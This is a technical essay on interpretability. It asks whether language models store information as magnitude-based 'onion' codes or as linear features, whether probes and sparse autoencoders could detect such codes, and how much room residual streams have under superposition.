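In the first round, a feed-forward network has to find the token whose amount is at least 1. The later tokens add up to at most 0.67 of any one vector, so a ramp between 0.67 and 1 identifies the first token. That takes two neurons for each possible token, or 60 in all. These neurons write the answer to a readable direction and subtract *E*[*t*] from the list. The next layer does the same for the second token, at 0.4 of the scale. Nine rounds take only 540 neurons, but they also take nine layers, more than a quarter of the depth of a 32-layer model. The ramps also get steeper, and in the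 ninth round the ramp has to rise between 0 and 0.00066, about 500 times as steeply as in the first.

A single wide layer can find which token is in a given place without peeling. To tell whether *b* is in fifth place, even if it also occurs elsewhere, the layer needs 31 thresholds on the amount of *E*[*b*], or 62 neurons. For ninth place it needs 511 thresholds, or 1,022 neurons, and 30 times as many to cover every token. If no token repeated, two thresholds would be enough, because the amount of *E*[*b*] would equal the scale of *b*'s position.

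That shortcut requires perpendicular token vectors, which a language model can't have because it has far more tokens than dimensions. If the vectors overlap by 0.016, the first token adds 0.016 to the reading of every other token, which is more than the sixth token's own contribution (0.010). The reader then has to remove the large items before it can read the small ones. Similarly, Csordás and colleagues found that an ordinary feed-forward probe trained to read the whole list at once from the onion vectors of width 64 failed, while a probe designed to peel them was 98% accurate.

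A transformer can also spread the rounds over its output tokens. Before it produces the fifth token, attention can fetch the four tokens it has already written, and the network can subtract them together from the stored list. This takes one round per output token and no extra depth, but it works only if the model recites the list from the beginning. If asked for the fifth item alone, the model has to run all the rounds before it answers. With linear slots, it needs only one weighted sum per candidate token.

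### Why next-token training favors linear structure

Cheap reading explains why a network would benefit from linear storage, but not why training would find it. A separate line of theory starts from the training objective. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, model text as the product of hidden yes-or-no concepts. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some concepts (royalty) and leaves others open (gender), and the full set of concepts determines the next word. The language model turns the context into a final activation vector *f*(*x*), gives each word an output vector *g*(*y*), and makes the probability of each word proportional to the exponential of their inner product. The odds of one word against another then depend only on a difference of output vectors:

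$$\log\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = \langle f(x),\, g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\rangle .$$

Suppose the odds of male against female are the same for rulers as for people in general, in every context that leaves gender open. Then *g*(king) − *g*(queen) and *g*(man) − *g*(woman) have the same inner product with the activation vector of every such context. These two difference vectors can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of those activation vectors, so gender has a single direction in the space the activation vectors span.

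Real odds rarely match this closely, so Jiang and colleagues add a second argument that does not need the assumption. Some contexts settle the gender, so the wrong word has probability zero. The model can approach zero only by making the inner product ever larger. In this situation, gradient descent is known to converge to the direction that separates the two groups of contexts by the widest margin. This direction is the same for every word pair, so the differences are parallel. The proofs cover a simplified subproblem, in which the model learns from contexts that each settle exactly one concept.

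In simulations by Jiang and colleagues with three to seven concepts and one dimension per concept, the difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. The representations were still reasonably linear when there were fewer dimensions than concepts. In LLaMA-2, a pretrained language model, the difference between the representations of French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned best with the output vectors of related concepts, but much less closely than in the simulations.

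*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) extends this account of the output layer by deriving that, at the optimum of next-token training, the inner product of the final activation vector and a word's output vector equals the word's log-probability plus a term that depends only on the context. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) concludes that the learned representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the underlying concepts. Such a mixture does not guarantee linear readout, since an onion is also a linear mixture. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) still describes why token prediction yields broadly useful representations as "incompletely understood".

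These results constrain how a network represents the information it needs for its next output, but they imply little about how it stores information for later. The GRUs were trained on the same kind of loss and also produced tokens through a linear output layer, yet they learned onion representations. At every output step the next token was linearly readable, as the theory would suggest, while the rest of the list was stored at smaller magnitudes.

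It also applies only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, whereas experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. In one study of traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness, linear probes worked best at layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as an open problem. The computation needed to read a feature may explain it better than the training objective does, because many later layers might use a feature stored in a middle layer.

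Transformers can use linear storage in their middle layers, at least when built by hand. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct transformers that predict the next word of an artificial language and keep each grammatical category in its own linear subspace of the residual stream. The number of layers grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar. The categories have perpendicular directions, so the construction does not test a network that is short of dimensions. It also does not show whether training would produce this kind of storage.

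### Where the cost argument is weakest

Nonlinear storage may still be worthwhile under this argument. The extra computation needed to decode the information grows with the number of layers that read it, while the benefit of saving space grows with the number of layers it must be stored across. Information that an early layer writes and only one late layer reads is therefore a good candidate for a nonlinear code.

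The argument is also weak for information that one layer writes and the next one uses. Making information easy for every later layer to read has no benefit if only one layer reads it, and training can fit that layer to whatever code the previous one writes. But a nonlinear code would save space in the residual stream for only one layer, so it would help only if the stream were short of space at that point.

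The case for linear storage is weakest for lists that a model always reads in the same order, because the reader needs only one subtraction per output. The GRUs are also evidence against another reason that Elhage and colleagues give, that gradient descent would struggle to learn a matching writer and reader. A transformer lacks the GRU's gate, which scales each token as it arrives, but its attention weights can also scale what they copy.

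Pretrained models also hold some knowledge that cannot be read out in one linear step. Lee and colleagues describe work on GPT-J and OLMo, two openly available language models, in which a linear map could take the activation vector for a country to the one for its capital. No such map worked for companies and their chief executives, although earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of fact well. The linear maps tended to work for pairs that often occur together in the training data. If models do tend to store facts in a form that takes little computation to read, they do not do so for every fact. The failure of a linear map is not evidence of magnitude codes, because a model may need several layers to look up a rarer fact.

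## The case that the usual tools could not have found magnitude codes

Researchers have reported many linear features in language models and few magnitude codes. We would expect this if linear storage is more efficient for a transformer, but also if the tools detect only linear storage. Csordás and colleagues warn that interpretability research is converging on such tools. To check what a network stores, researchers usually change a whole activation vector, a single entry of it, a linear subspace or a direction from a sparse autoencoder, and then look at the output. Swapping a whole vector replaces everything in it. The other edits assume that each item has its own directions, but in an onion no direction belongs to a single position.

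### What the lack of reports is worth

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that finding many linear features is only weak evidence that all features are linear. Researchers have had a lot of success with linear features, but he thinks it is dangerous to assume that these are typical. A tool that finds only some features can still turn up examples of worrying behavior in a model, but certifying a model as safe by cataloging its features and checking each one requires a tool that misses none.

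Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He thinks the field has since moved away from the strong hypothesis, and that sparse autoencoders are useful for exploration rather than for finding a model's true variables. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. In another 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues point out that evidence for one linear feature does not show that another is linear.

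The lack of reported magnitude codes is stronger evidence against them if the tools were likely to find them. Suppose someone starts at even odds that large transformers use such codes. If the tools would have caught them nine times in ten, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 9%. If the tools would have caught them only one time in ten, it should fall only to 47%. The onion networks give some idea of which case is closer, because Csordás and colleagues ran several tools on them.

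### Probes and subspace searches on an onion

The researchers trained five probes on the stored vectors of their width-64 networks. A linear probe and a small feed-forward network produced the whole list at once. Two recurrent probes produced it token by token, and only one of them received its own output back as input. The fifth probe peels, using a learned vector for each token and a learned scale for each position. The table gives the share of lists that each probe decoded.

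| Probe | Onion networks (trained with feedback) | Networks with linear subspaces (trained without feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Small feed-forward network | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Recurrent, no feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Peeling | 0.97 | 0.96 |

At width 128, the linear probe decoded 31% of the lists from the networks trained with feedback and the small feed-forward probe decoded 55%, while the peeling probe decoded all of them. Standard probes would therefore have missed much of what the onion code stores. A researcher could also have misread the 31% as a sign that the network stores the list linearly but noisily.

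A probe for a single position can mislead in the other direction. In the worked example of three-token lists, a researcher who tested only the first token would correctly report a linear feature for that token. Probe accuracy that falls steadily with position would be a clue to a magnitude code, but a network that forgets later tokens would produce the same pattern. Checking whether the network can still produce the later tokens would distinguish the two cases.

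The worked example also shows why the subspace search failed on the narrow networks. The list *aba* has amounts 1.16 of *E*[*a*] and 0.40 of *E*[*b*], and *bab* has these amounts reversed. Copying the *E*[*a*] amount from *bab* to *aba* gives 0.40 and 0.40, which is not the stored form of any three-token list. Copying along the line that contains all eight vectors replaces the whole list, and copying at right angles to it changes nothing. No rotation allows replacing one token alone.

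Csordás and colleagues could learn from these failures because their networks repeated 97% of the lists, so the information had to be in the vector. That mismatch led them to look at the gates. In a language model, a failed probe is much less informative, because the model may not have the feature or may store it at another token position. Researchers sometimes follow up on such failures, as with the Othello model.

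Probes can also fail for reasons unrelated to magnitude. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* describes how linear probes and sparse autoencoders can fail even when the storage is linear. When features are in superposition, a boundary that is straight in feature space may not be straight in the smaller activation space. Sparse coding, which solves a separate search problem for every activation vector, can still recover the features. On an onion, it would return the amounts, 1.16 and 0.40 for *aba*, but someone would still have to work out that they encode an order.

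### What a sparse autoencoder would find

A sparse autoencoder has the same difficulty. Trained on the eight vectors of the worked example, it could learn one dictionary entry, or latent, for *E*[*a*] and one for *E*[*b*]. These two latents would reproduce every vector exactly, so the reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, would be zero. But six of the eight lists would activate both latents and differ only in how strongly they activate each one.

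With longer lists, the autoencoder may leave out some tokens altogether. In an ideal onion with *g* = 0.4 and nine different tokens, the first four tokens account for 99.93% of the vector's squared length. An autoencoder trained to minimize squared error would therefore gain almost nothing by representing the other five, even though the network cannot repeat the list without them. The magnitudes may decay more slowly in trained networks, which would make this problem smaller.

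A larger dictionary can hide the code in another way. Smith recounts the point that a wide enough autoencoder could learn a separate latent for every data point. With one latent for each of the eight lists, only one would be active at a time instead of two. The training objective would favor this sparser solution, and the order would then appear as eight unrelated features.

The best recent evidence for treating autoencoder latents as a model's real features comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that a model's activation vectors are sums of a few fixed directions, and derive from this that larger autoencoders should keep the features that smaller ones find. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features found with roughly 4,000 latents had matches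 at all five larger sizes. This is some evidence that autoencoders converge on a fixed set of features, whereas Smith wrote in 2024 that he knew of none, even in toy models.

But an onion would also meet their assumption if each token counts as one feature and the stored amount as its value. Their theory counts a feature's activations as recovered if some latent is active on largely the same inputs, and the latent for *E*[*a*] would meet that standard. Stable latents are therefore good evidence that the directions are real, but they don't show what the strengths along those directions mean.

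An autoencoder can also miss structure that a linear probe finds easily. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a two-layer transformer trained to answer questions about statements such as "Alice lives in Paris". The network marked each fact with an address, roughly the sum of a vector for the person and one for the relation. Linear probes decoded the addresses with 100% accuracy, and changing an address made the model retrieve a different fact. Autoencoders did not recover the joint address as clean individual latents, although the model kept its full accuracy when it ran on their reconstructions. If autoencoders can miss a linear code in a toy model even when their reconstructions preserve its accuracy, their failure to find magnitude codes in large models is weak evidence that those codes are absent.

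### The graded-latents experiment

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, tests how sparse autoencoders represent the relative code in *Order by Scale*. The researchers trained several autoencoders on the toy transformer's activations and looked for latents whose strength varied with the order of the token pair.

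In one of the autoencoders, the strength of a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value, so the order signal was concentrated in very few latents. Rescaling this one latent while the model was running swapped 49.8% of all the model's outputs, or 77.8% of those where the latent was active.

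If rescaling has no effect where a latent is zero, the two percentages imply that the latent was active for about 64% of outputs. For the other 36%, something else must encode the order, perhaps another latent or the part of the activation vector that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Even where the latent is active, it does not fully explain the order, since more than a fifth of those outputs did not swap. The correlation of 0.807 means that the latent accounts for about 65% of the variation in the attention difference.

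The result is evidence against the claim that autoencoders cannot find magnitude codes, because one autoencoder captured most of this code in a single latent that researchers could find and use. But they found it by comparing every latent with a quantity that earlier work on the same toy model had already identified. Nobody has such a quantity for a language model. A researcher who labeled the latent by the inputs that activate it would have seen that it was active for most pairs, and might have discarded it as uninformative.

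### Tests that could detect a magnitude code

The most direct test is to rescale one component and leave the others alone. Suppose a vector stores "*a*, then *b*" as *E*[*a*] + 0.4 *E*[*b*]. If the network uses an onion, multiplying the *b* component by 2 should leave the output unchanged, but multiplying it by 3 should make the network produce *b* first, because 3 × 0.4 is larger than 1. If *b* instead has its own slot for second place, the network should still produce *b* second in both cases. Multiplying the whole vector by 3 would also help, because it should disrupt a code that depends on absolute magnitudes but not one that depends only on relative magnitudes.

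Rescaling requires guessing which components to change. A search with fewer assumptions checks whether a latent's meaning changes across its whole range of strengths. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes presence-coding features, which indicate that something is there, from value-coding features, whose strength gives a value, such as a coordinate. A weak activation of a presence-coding feature should mean the same thing as a strong one, only less clearly or with less certainty.

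In the worked example, however, the latent for *E*[*a*] can have seven different strengths above zero, one for each set of places where *a* can occur.

| Strength of the *E*[*a*] latent | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places where *a* occurs | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1 | 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |

Researchers often label latents by the inputs that activate them most strongly. Here the four strongest lists all start with *a*, so the label would be "the list starts with *a*", and the three weaker ones would look like errors. Smith noticed a milder version of this in small language models, where latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural appeared to have a narrower meaning when he looked at their strongest examples. Sorting the examples by strength and labeling each band separately would reveal the pattern in the table, at least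 when the bands are as far apart as they are here, but interference would blur the bands in a large model.

Peeling probes are the most specific of these tests and the hardest to apply to a language model. The probe in the GRU experiment had to learn a vector for each of 30 tokens, and its designers knew that the network stored a list and the order in which it would output the tokens. A good place to start would be a list that the language model can demonstrably recite from a single activation vector, because a linear probe's failure to read that list would need an explanation.

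### Decoders that find too much

Stronger tools raise the opposite problem, because they can succeed on networks that have no onion. The peeling probe reaches 96% on the networks with linear subspaces, and the onion edit also works on the widest networks. If Csordás and colleagues had used only these two tools, they would have reported onions at every width.

The problem gets much worse with more flexible decoders. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a general form of the swapping experiment. A researcher proposes an algorithm a network might be running, passes the network's activations through an invertible map, swaps the part meant to hold one of the algorithm's variables, and maps the result back. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the researcher concludes that the network implements it. The subspace search restricts the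 map to a rotation, but a search for arbitrary nonlinear codes would allow any invertible map.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily flexible, any network can be matched to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions such as that different inputs produce different activations. They also tested this on language models with random weights, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". An untrained network can't do this task, yet with a flexible enough map the swaps came out as predicted 100% of the time. The map had evidently learned to do the task itself. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

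A partial remedy is to run the same decoder on a network that cannot have the structure, as a control. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler during training, so a trained network could still be distinguished from a random one by the simplicity of the map it needed. The phoneme study included a similar control and found no decline in size with position in untrained LSTMs. An unusual shape in activation space is also not enough to show that a code is nonlinear. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* concludes that ordinary linear superposition can produce elaborate arrangements of features when the features are correlated in the data.

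Linear probes have a version of this problem too, which weakens the positive evidence for linear storage. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, built networks whose input depends on two numbers. In a network with random weights and a width of about 100, a linear probe already recovered both numbers almost perfectly. They then reversed the prediction, using the two numbers to predict the activation. At a width of 1024, the numbers explained about 20% of the activation in the random network and 99% in one trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

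Their point applies to onions. In the worked example, "the second token is *b*" is not linearly readable from the stored vector, but it would be linearly readable from a wide enough layer of random neurons that takes that vector as input. A researcher who probed the neurons instead of the stored vector would find a linear feature even though the network stores a magnitude code. The probe's success would show that the information is present and that a later layer could use it, but not how the network had stored it. A linear probe that succeeds on a transformer's feed-forward neurons is therefore no evidence against a magnitude code in the residual stream that feeds them.

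## How much fits in a residual stream

If the usual tools cannot show whether large models use magnitude codes, it helps to know how much the models would gain from them. Csordás and colleagues give a crowded residual stream as the reason a model would use such codes. How crowded the stream is depends on its width *d*, the number of features *m* that the model can represent, and the number *k* that are active on a given input. The known capacity results depend much more on *k* than on *m*.

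### The width needed in the worst case

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be to store *m* features linearly so that a decoder can recover every feature's value on every possible input. They assume that the values lie between −1 and 1 and that at most *k* features are active at once. The required width depends on the decoder.

| Decoder | Width, up to a constant factor | Status |
|---|---|---|
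| Any procedure | $k\log(m/k)$ | enough |
| One weighted sum per feature | $k^2\log m$ | enough |
| One weighted sum per feature | $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ | the least that can work |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that took shape around 2006. Among all sets of feature values that would produce the observed activation vector, its decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. The information survives because, at this width, no combination of 2*k* random representation vectors cancels out, almost certainly. Two inputs with *k* active features each differ in at most 2*k* features, so they cannot produce the same vector. This must hold for every possible set of 2*k* features, and the logarithm of the number of such sets is of order *k* log(*m*/*k*).

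For linear readout, a random construction shows that a width of order $k^2\log m$ is enough. Each feature gets a random vector with entries of $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, which also serves as its probe. The overlap of two such vectors is the average of *d* coin flips worth +1 or −1, so the chance that it exceeds μ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are about $m^2/2$ pairs, so once *d* is above $4\ln m/\mu^2$, the expected number of pairs that exceed μ is less than one, and at least one choice of vectors keeps every overlap below μ. Let ε be the tolerated readout error. Setting μ to ε/*k* keeps the total error below ε, because at most *k* active features each add less than ε/*k* to a reading. The resulting width is $4k^2\ln m/\varepsilon^2$.

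The proof that linear readout cannot do much better uses a square matrix with one row per probe and one column per feature. Each entry is a probe's response to a feature, and the diagonal entries must be close to 1. Every response passes through a vector of length *d*, so the matrix has rank at most *d*. A theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003 shows that a low-rank matrix with ones on the diagonal must have at least one sizable entry elsewhere. If *d* is too small, some probe therefore responds by more than ε/*k* to a feature it should ignore.

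A single such pair does little harm, because the reading fails only if *k* active features push the same probe in the same direction. Garg and colleagues apply Alon's theorem to every group of *m*/(4*k* + 1) features and find an interfering pair in each. Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, then implies that interfering pairs are common enough that at least one probe responds to 2*k* other features. At least *k* of these responses have the same sign. An input that activates exactly *k* of the features with same-sign responses shifts the reading by more than *k* × ε/*k* = ε. The same argument works for yes-or-no features read with a threshold.

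So the number of features can grow exponentially with the width, even with linear readout, but the number of active features can grow only about as fast as the square root of the width. These bounds are hard to apply directly to a language model. With a million features (*m*), 100 of them active (*k*), and a tolerance of one half, the proof's formula gives a width of about 2.2 million. That is more than twice the number of features, so a network that wide could give each feature its own dimension. The lower bound does not help either, because at this tolerance it applies only when there are more than 20*k*³ features, which is 20 million when 100 are active. Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in *k* around log *m*, which is about 14 for a million features.

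### Typical inputs

In the worst case, an input activates the *k* features that interfere most with one probe. With a million features, there are about $10^{442}$ ways to choose 100 of them, and a language model can tolerate errors on some of these combinations. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) therefore fixes one set of active features, draws all the directions at random, and bounds the probability that any of the *m* readings is wrong by more than ε.

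The interference in one reading is a sum of *k* overlaps. Overlaps between random directions are as often negative as positive, so they mostly cancel. Each has a variance of 1/*d*, and the sum has a variance of at most *k*/*d* if no active feature is stronger than 1. Vompa proves that the chance of an error of size *t* or more in one reading is at most $2e^{-dt^2/2k}$. Adding this up over all *m* features gives the condition

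$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and there is no other source of noise. Any noise uses up part of the same tolerance.

The required width is now proportional to *k* log *m* rather than *k*² log *m*. In the example with a million features and 100 active, it falls from 2.2 million to about 15,300 for a failure probability of 1%. The compressed-sensing result scales the same way, except with log(*m*/*k*) in place of log *m*. On typical inputs, a linear readout therefore needs only a moderate factor more width than the best possible decoder, and the large gap in the worst-case table mostly disappears.

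Vompa checked the estimates in simulations with 2 to 24 active features, up to 4,096 total features and up to 512 dimensions. A bell-curve approximation of the failure rate became accurate as failures became rare. Vompa calls applying the result to language models speculative. The theorem assumes directions drawn independently of the input, whereas a trained model learns its directions from text in which some features regularly occur together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose directions may overlap in a way that helps the model read both but could make "Christmas in July" harder to read.

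### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

We can also use the bell-curve approximation to estimate how many errors a linear readout would make at a given width. Assume that each feature has a random direction of length 1, its probe is the same direction, and every active feature has strength 1. The reading for an inactive feature then averages 0, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/d}$. The reading for an active feature averages 1 with almost the same spread, so a threshold of one half is midway between the two averages.

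With 100 active features and a width of 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.156, and the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero. An inactive feature crosses it with a probability of about 0.0007, so a million features produce about 690 false detections per input, or almost seven for each active feature. At a width of 12,288, the threshold is 5.5 standard deviations above zero, and the expected rate is about one false detection in every 65 inputs. Tripling the width reduces the errors by a factor of more than 40,000, so modest changes in the assumptions can determine whether a model seems to have far too little room or plenty.

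One such assumption is the threshold of one half, which is a poor choice when inactive features outnumber active ones by 10,000 to 1. At a threshold of 0.7, the narrower model would make about four false detections and miss about three of the 100 active features. A neuron can learn such a threshold through its bias.

The figure of 690 also assumes that something reads every feature. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer computes only as many weighted sums as it has neurons. If a layer had 16,000 neurons and each tested for one feature, about 11 of them would respond wrongly at a threshold of one half.

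Assuming that all features have equal strength makes the problem look easier than it is. Interference depends on the sum of the squared strengths, so one feature of strength 10 causes as much as 100 features of strength 1. Adding one such feature to the example raises the false detections at width 4,096 from 690 to about 12,000, the same increase as halving the width. A network could avoid this by giving the strong feature a direction perpendicular to the others, or by subtracting it before reading the others.

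Some evidence suggests that feature strengths in language models are very unequal. Vompa trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on one layer of Qwen3-4B, an openly available language model, with up to 32 active features per vector. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised the prediction loss from a baseline of 1.98. The loss rose by 0.100 with a standard autoencoder, which reads all its features in one step, and by 0.041 with one that repeatedly finds and subtracts the strongest feature. A third design, which corrects all its estimates together, did about as well as the standard one or worse. Vompa's explanation is that a few very strong activations in language models distort the reading of weaker ones unless the decoder subtracts them first. The experiment used only short, simple stories and a single layer. It tested decoders that a researcher attached to the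 model, so it is not evidence that the model itself reads its features by subtraction.

### The same calculation for the repeat task

We can check this kind of estimate against the GRU experiment, because we know at which widths the networks stored their lists linearly. A full list activates nine of the 270 token-position combinations. For each position, a linear readout scores the 30 possible tokens and picks the highest-scoring one, so it errs when a wrong token outscores the right one.

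With random directions, the right token's score averages 1 and a wrong token's averages 0. The difference between the two scores has variance 17/*d*. Each of the eight tokens at other positions adds 2/*d* because it interferes with both scores, and the overlap between the right and wrong tokens adds 1/*d*. A list involves 9 × 29 = 261 comparisons, which gives the following expected number of confusions.

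| Width | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Expected confusions per list | 6.8 | 0.8 | 0.014 |

Random directions would therefore begin to work somewhere between widths 128 and 256. The GRUs with feedback became linearly readable over about the same range. A linear probe decoded 31% of their lists at width 128 and 89% at width 256. But the GRUs without feedback were already linearly readable at width 64, where random directions would cause almost seven confusions per list, so the match does not confirm that networks turn to linear storage once it fits.

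Trained directions can need less width than random ones, in this case a quarter to half as much. A trained network can, for example, give each position its own slot, which removes all interference between positions. Estimates based on random directions therefore give a width that is enough without any special arrangement, but a trained network may need much less.

It is unclear how much of this advantage carries over to language. The repeat task is unusually orderly because exactly one token occupies each position. Some features of text also exclude each other, such as the possible languages of a sentence, but many can occur in almost any combination.

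### Widths and active features in current models

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Alibaba Qwen team's report on sparse autoencoders for several of its recent open-weight models, lists those models' widths. The table applies the earlier assumptions (a million features, random directions, equal strengths and a threshold of one half) to those widths.

| Model | Width | False detections, 50 active | False detections, 100 active |
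|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 0.2 | 170 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 3 | 690 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 690 | 12,000 |

The last model has the most parameters but the narrowest residual stream, the same width as that of the two-billion-parameter model in the same series. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. So the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much room a model has in its residual stream.

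The figures of 50 and 100 active features also come from *Qwen-Scope*, but they are settings rather than measurements. The Qwen team's autoencoders keep the 50 or 100 strongest latents for every vector and set the others to zero. Figures for other models also partly reflect researchers' choices. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses autoencoders from the Gemma Scope collection on a Gemma model of width 2,304, and reports averages of 59 to 141 active features, depending on the layer. For each layer, the paper uses the autoencoder whose average is closest to 100.

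The true number of active features could be larger. Autoencoders do not reproduce activations exactly, and what they leave out may contain further features. Before training its autoencoders, the Qwen team also removed activation vectors of extreme length, which were most common at the first token of a text in two of the smaller models. An autoencoder would also count only the few directions an onion uses, not the items stored along them.

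The total number of features is even less certain. Peng and colleagues describe it as unknown and likely very large. When they looked for known categories such as places and species in their autoencoders, the two largest autoencoders, with about 65,000 and 131,000 latents, recovered them best.

This uncertainty matters much less, because the required width grows slowly with the total number of features. With 100 features active per input, random directions need a width of about 12,600 for a million features and about 18,000 for a billion to keep false detections to one in a hundred inputs. Halving the number of active features to 50 halves the width for a million features to about 6,300. Describing the same activations with a smaller dictionary doesn't avoid this requirement, because it can increase the number of active entries. Peng and colleagues prove that if every input is an exact combination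 of at most *K* features, and the inputs are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must use at least 2*K* entries on some of them.

### How short of room large models are

A language model of width 4,096 with a million features has about 60 times as many features per dimension as the GRU of width 64. But Vompa's condition suggests a different measure of crowding, *k* ln *m* divided by *d*, which can be called the load. The load was 0.79 for the GRU of width 64 and 0.39 at width 128. For the language model, it is 0.34 if 100 features are active and 0.17 if 50 are, less than half the load of the narrower GRU in both cases.

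Even Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with a width of 2,048, has a load of only 0.67 at 100 active features. The GRUs without feedback still stored most of their lists in a linearly readable form at a load of 0.79. The comparison is rough because the repeat task is so orderly, but it greatly weakens the argument that the number of features alone must push large models away from linear storage.

Large transformers also have enough information capacity. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits, or less than half a bit for each activation in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

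A nonlinear code could still save some width. Vompa notes that a network could in principle store the identities and strengths of the active features, which would take a width of order *k*. Linear storage with the best decoder needs more width by a factor of log(*m*/*k*), or about nine in the running example before constants. With the nonlinear code, a small error in a stored identity would produce an entirely different feature instead of a slightly wrong strength, and Vompa expects such abrupt codes to be very hard to learn by gradient descent. Onions are less brittle, but Garg and colleagues say the capacity of codes like the onion is an open question.

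A narrow model with many active features would benefit most from such a code, though it would also need computation to decode it. Models of the widths in the table may be narrow enough to benefit, particularly if the actual number of active features is several hundred. At 300 active features and a width of 2,048, the load would be about 2, well above any load at which the GRUs stored their lists linearly.

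The model may also have few active features because it lacks room and has dropped the less useful ones. An autoencoder would then find that the remaining features appear to fit comfortably in the stream. Comparing models of different widths trained on the same data would help separate the two explanations. If the number of active features grew in proportion to the width, that would suggest that models fill whatever space they have.

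These figures are averages over many token positions, and a magnitude code might be worthwhile at only a few of them. A position that holds a list of nine items as well as the usual 100 features is more crowded than average, but at width 4,096 the nine extra active features raise the load only from 0.34 to 0.37.

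## What layer normalization erases and what it keeps

The width estimates and the peeling example both left out layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. This removes the vector's overall length but keeps the ratios between its components. An onion relies on those ratios, so layer normalization does not prevent a transformer from using one.

### Why the overall length disappears

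LayerNorm is the original form of layer normalization, and most current language models use the variant RMSNorm. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, define the two for an activation vector *h* with *d* entries as

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma\odot\frac{h}{r(h)},\qquad r(h)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i h_i^2+\varepsilon},$$

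$$\text{LayerNorm}(h)=\gamma\odot\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i (h_i-\mu)^2+\varepsilon},$$

where μ is the average of the entries. Training sets γ and β, which are then the same for every input, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Now multiply *h* by a positive number α and ignore ε. Then

$$r(\alpha h)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i\alpha^2h_i^2}=\alpha\, r(h),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\alpha h}{r(\alpha h)}=\frac{h}{r(h)}.$$

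The same thing happens in LayerNorm, because α multiplies both μ and σ. Making the vector twice or ten times as long therefore doesn't change the numbers the next layer receives.

The model normalizes the final activation vector once more just before it scores the possible next words. Kanavalau and colleagues derive from this that the gradient of the training loss has no component along that vector, so changing only the vector's length cannot lower the loss.

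### Ratios and a reference component

The table uses a vector with three perpendicular components: an amount of *E*[*a*], an amount of *E*[*b*] and a reference component that normally has size 2 on every input. The first row adds this reference to the stored list *aba* from the earlier example. The RMSNorm column assumes γ is 1.

| Vector | Before RMSNorm | After RMSNorm | Ratio of *a* to *b* | Ratio of *a* to reference |
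|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aba* | 1.16, 0.40, 2.00 | 0.86, 0.30, 1.48 | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| *aba*, whole vector tripled | 3.48, 1.20, 6.00 | 0.86, 0.30, 1.48 | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| *abb* | 1.00, 0.56, 2.00 | 0.75, 0.42, 1.50 | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| *aba*, only the list doubled | 2.32, 0.80, 2.00 | 1.27, 0.44, 1.09 | 2.9 | 1.16 |

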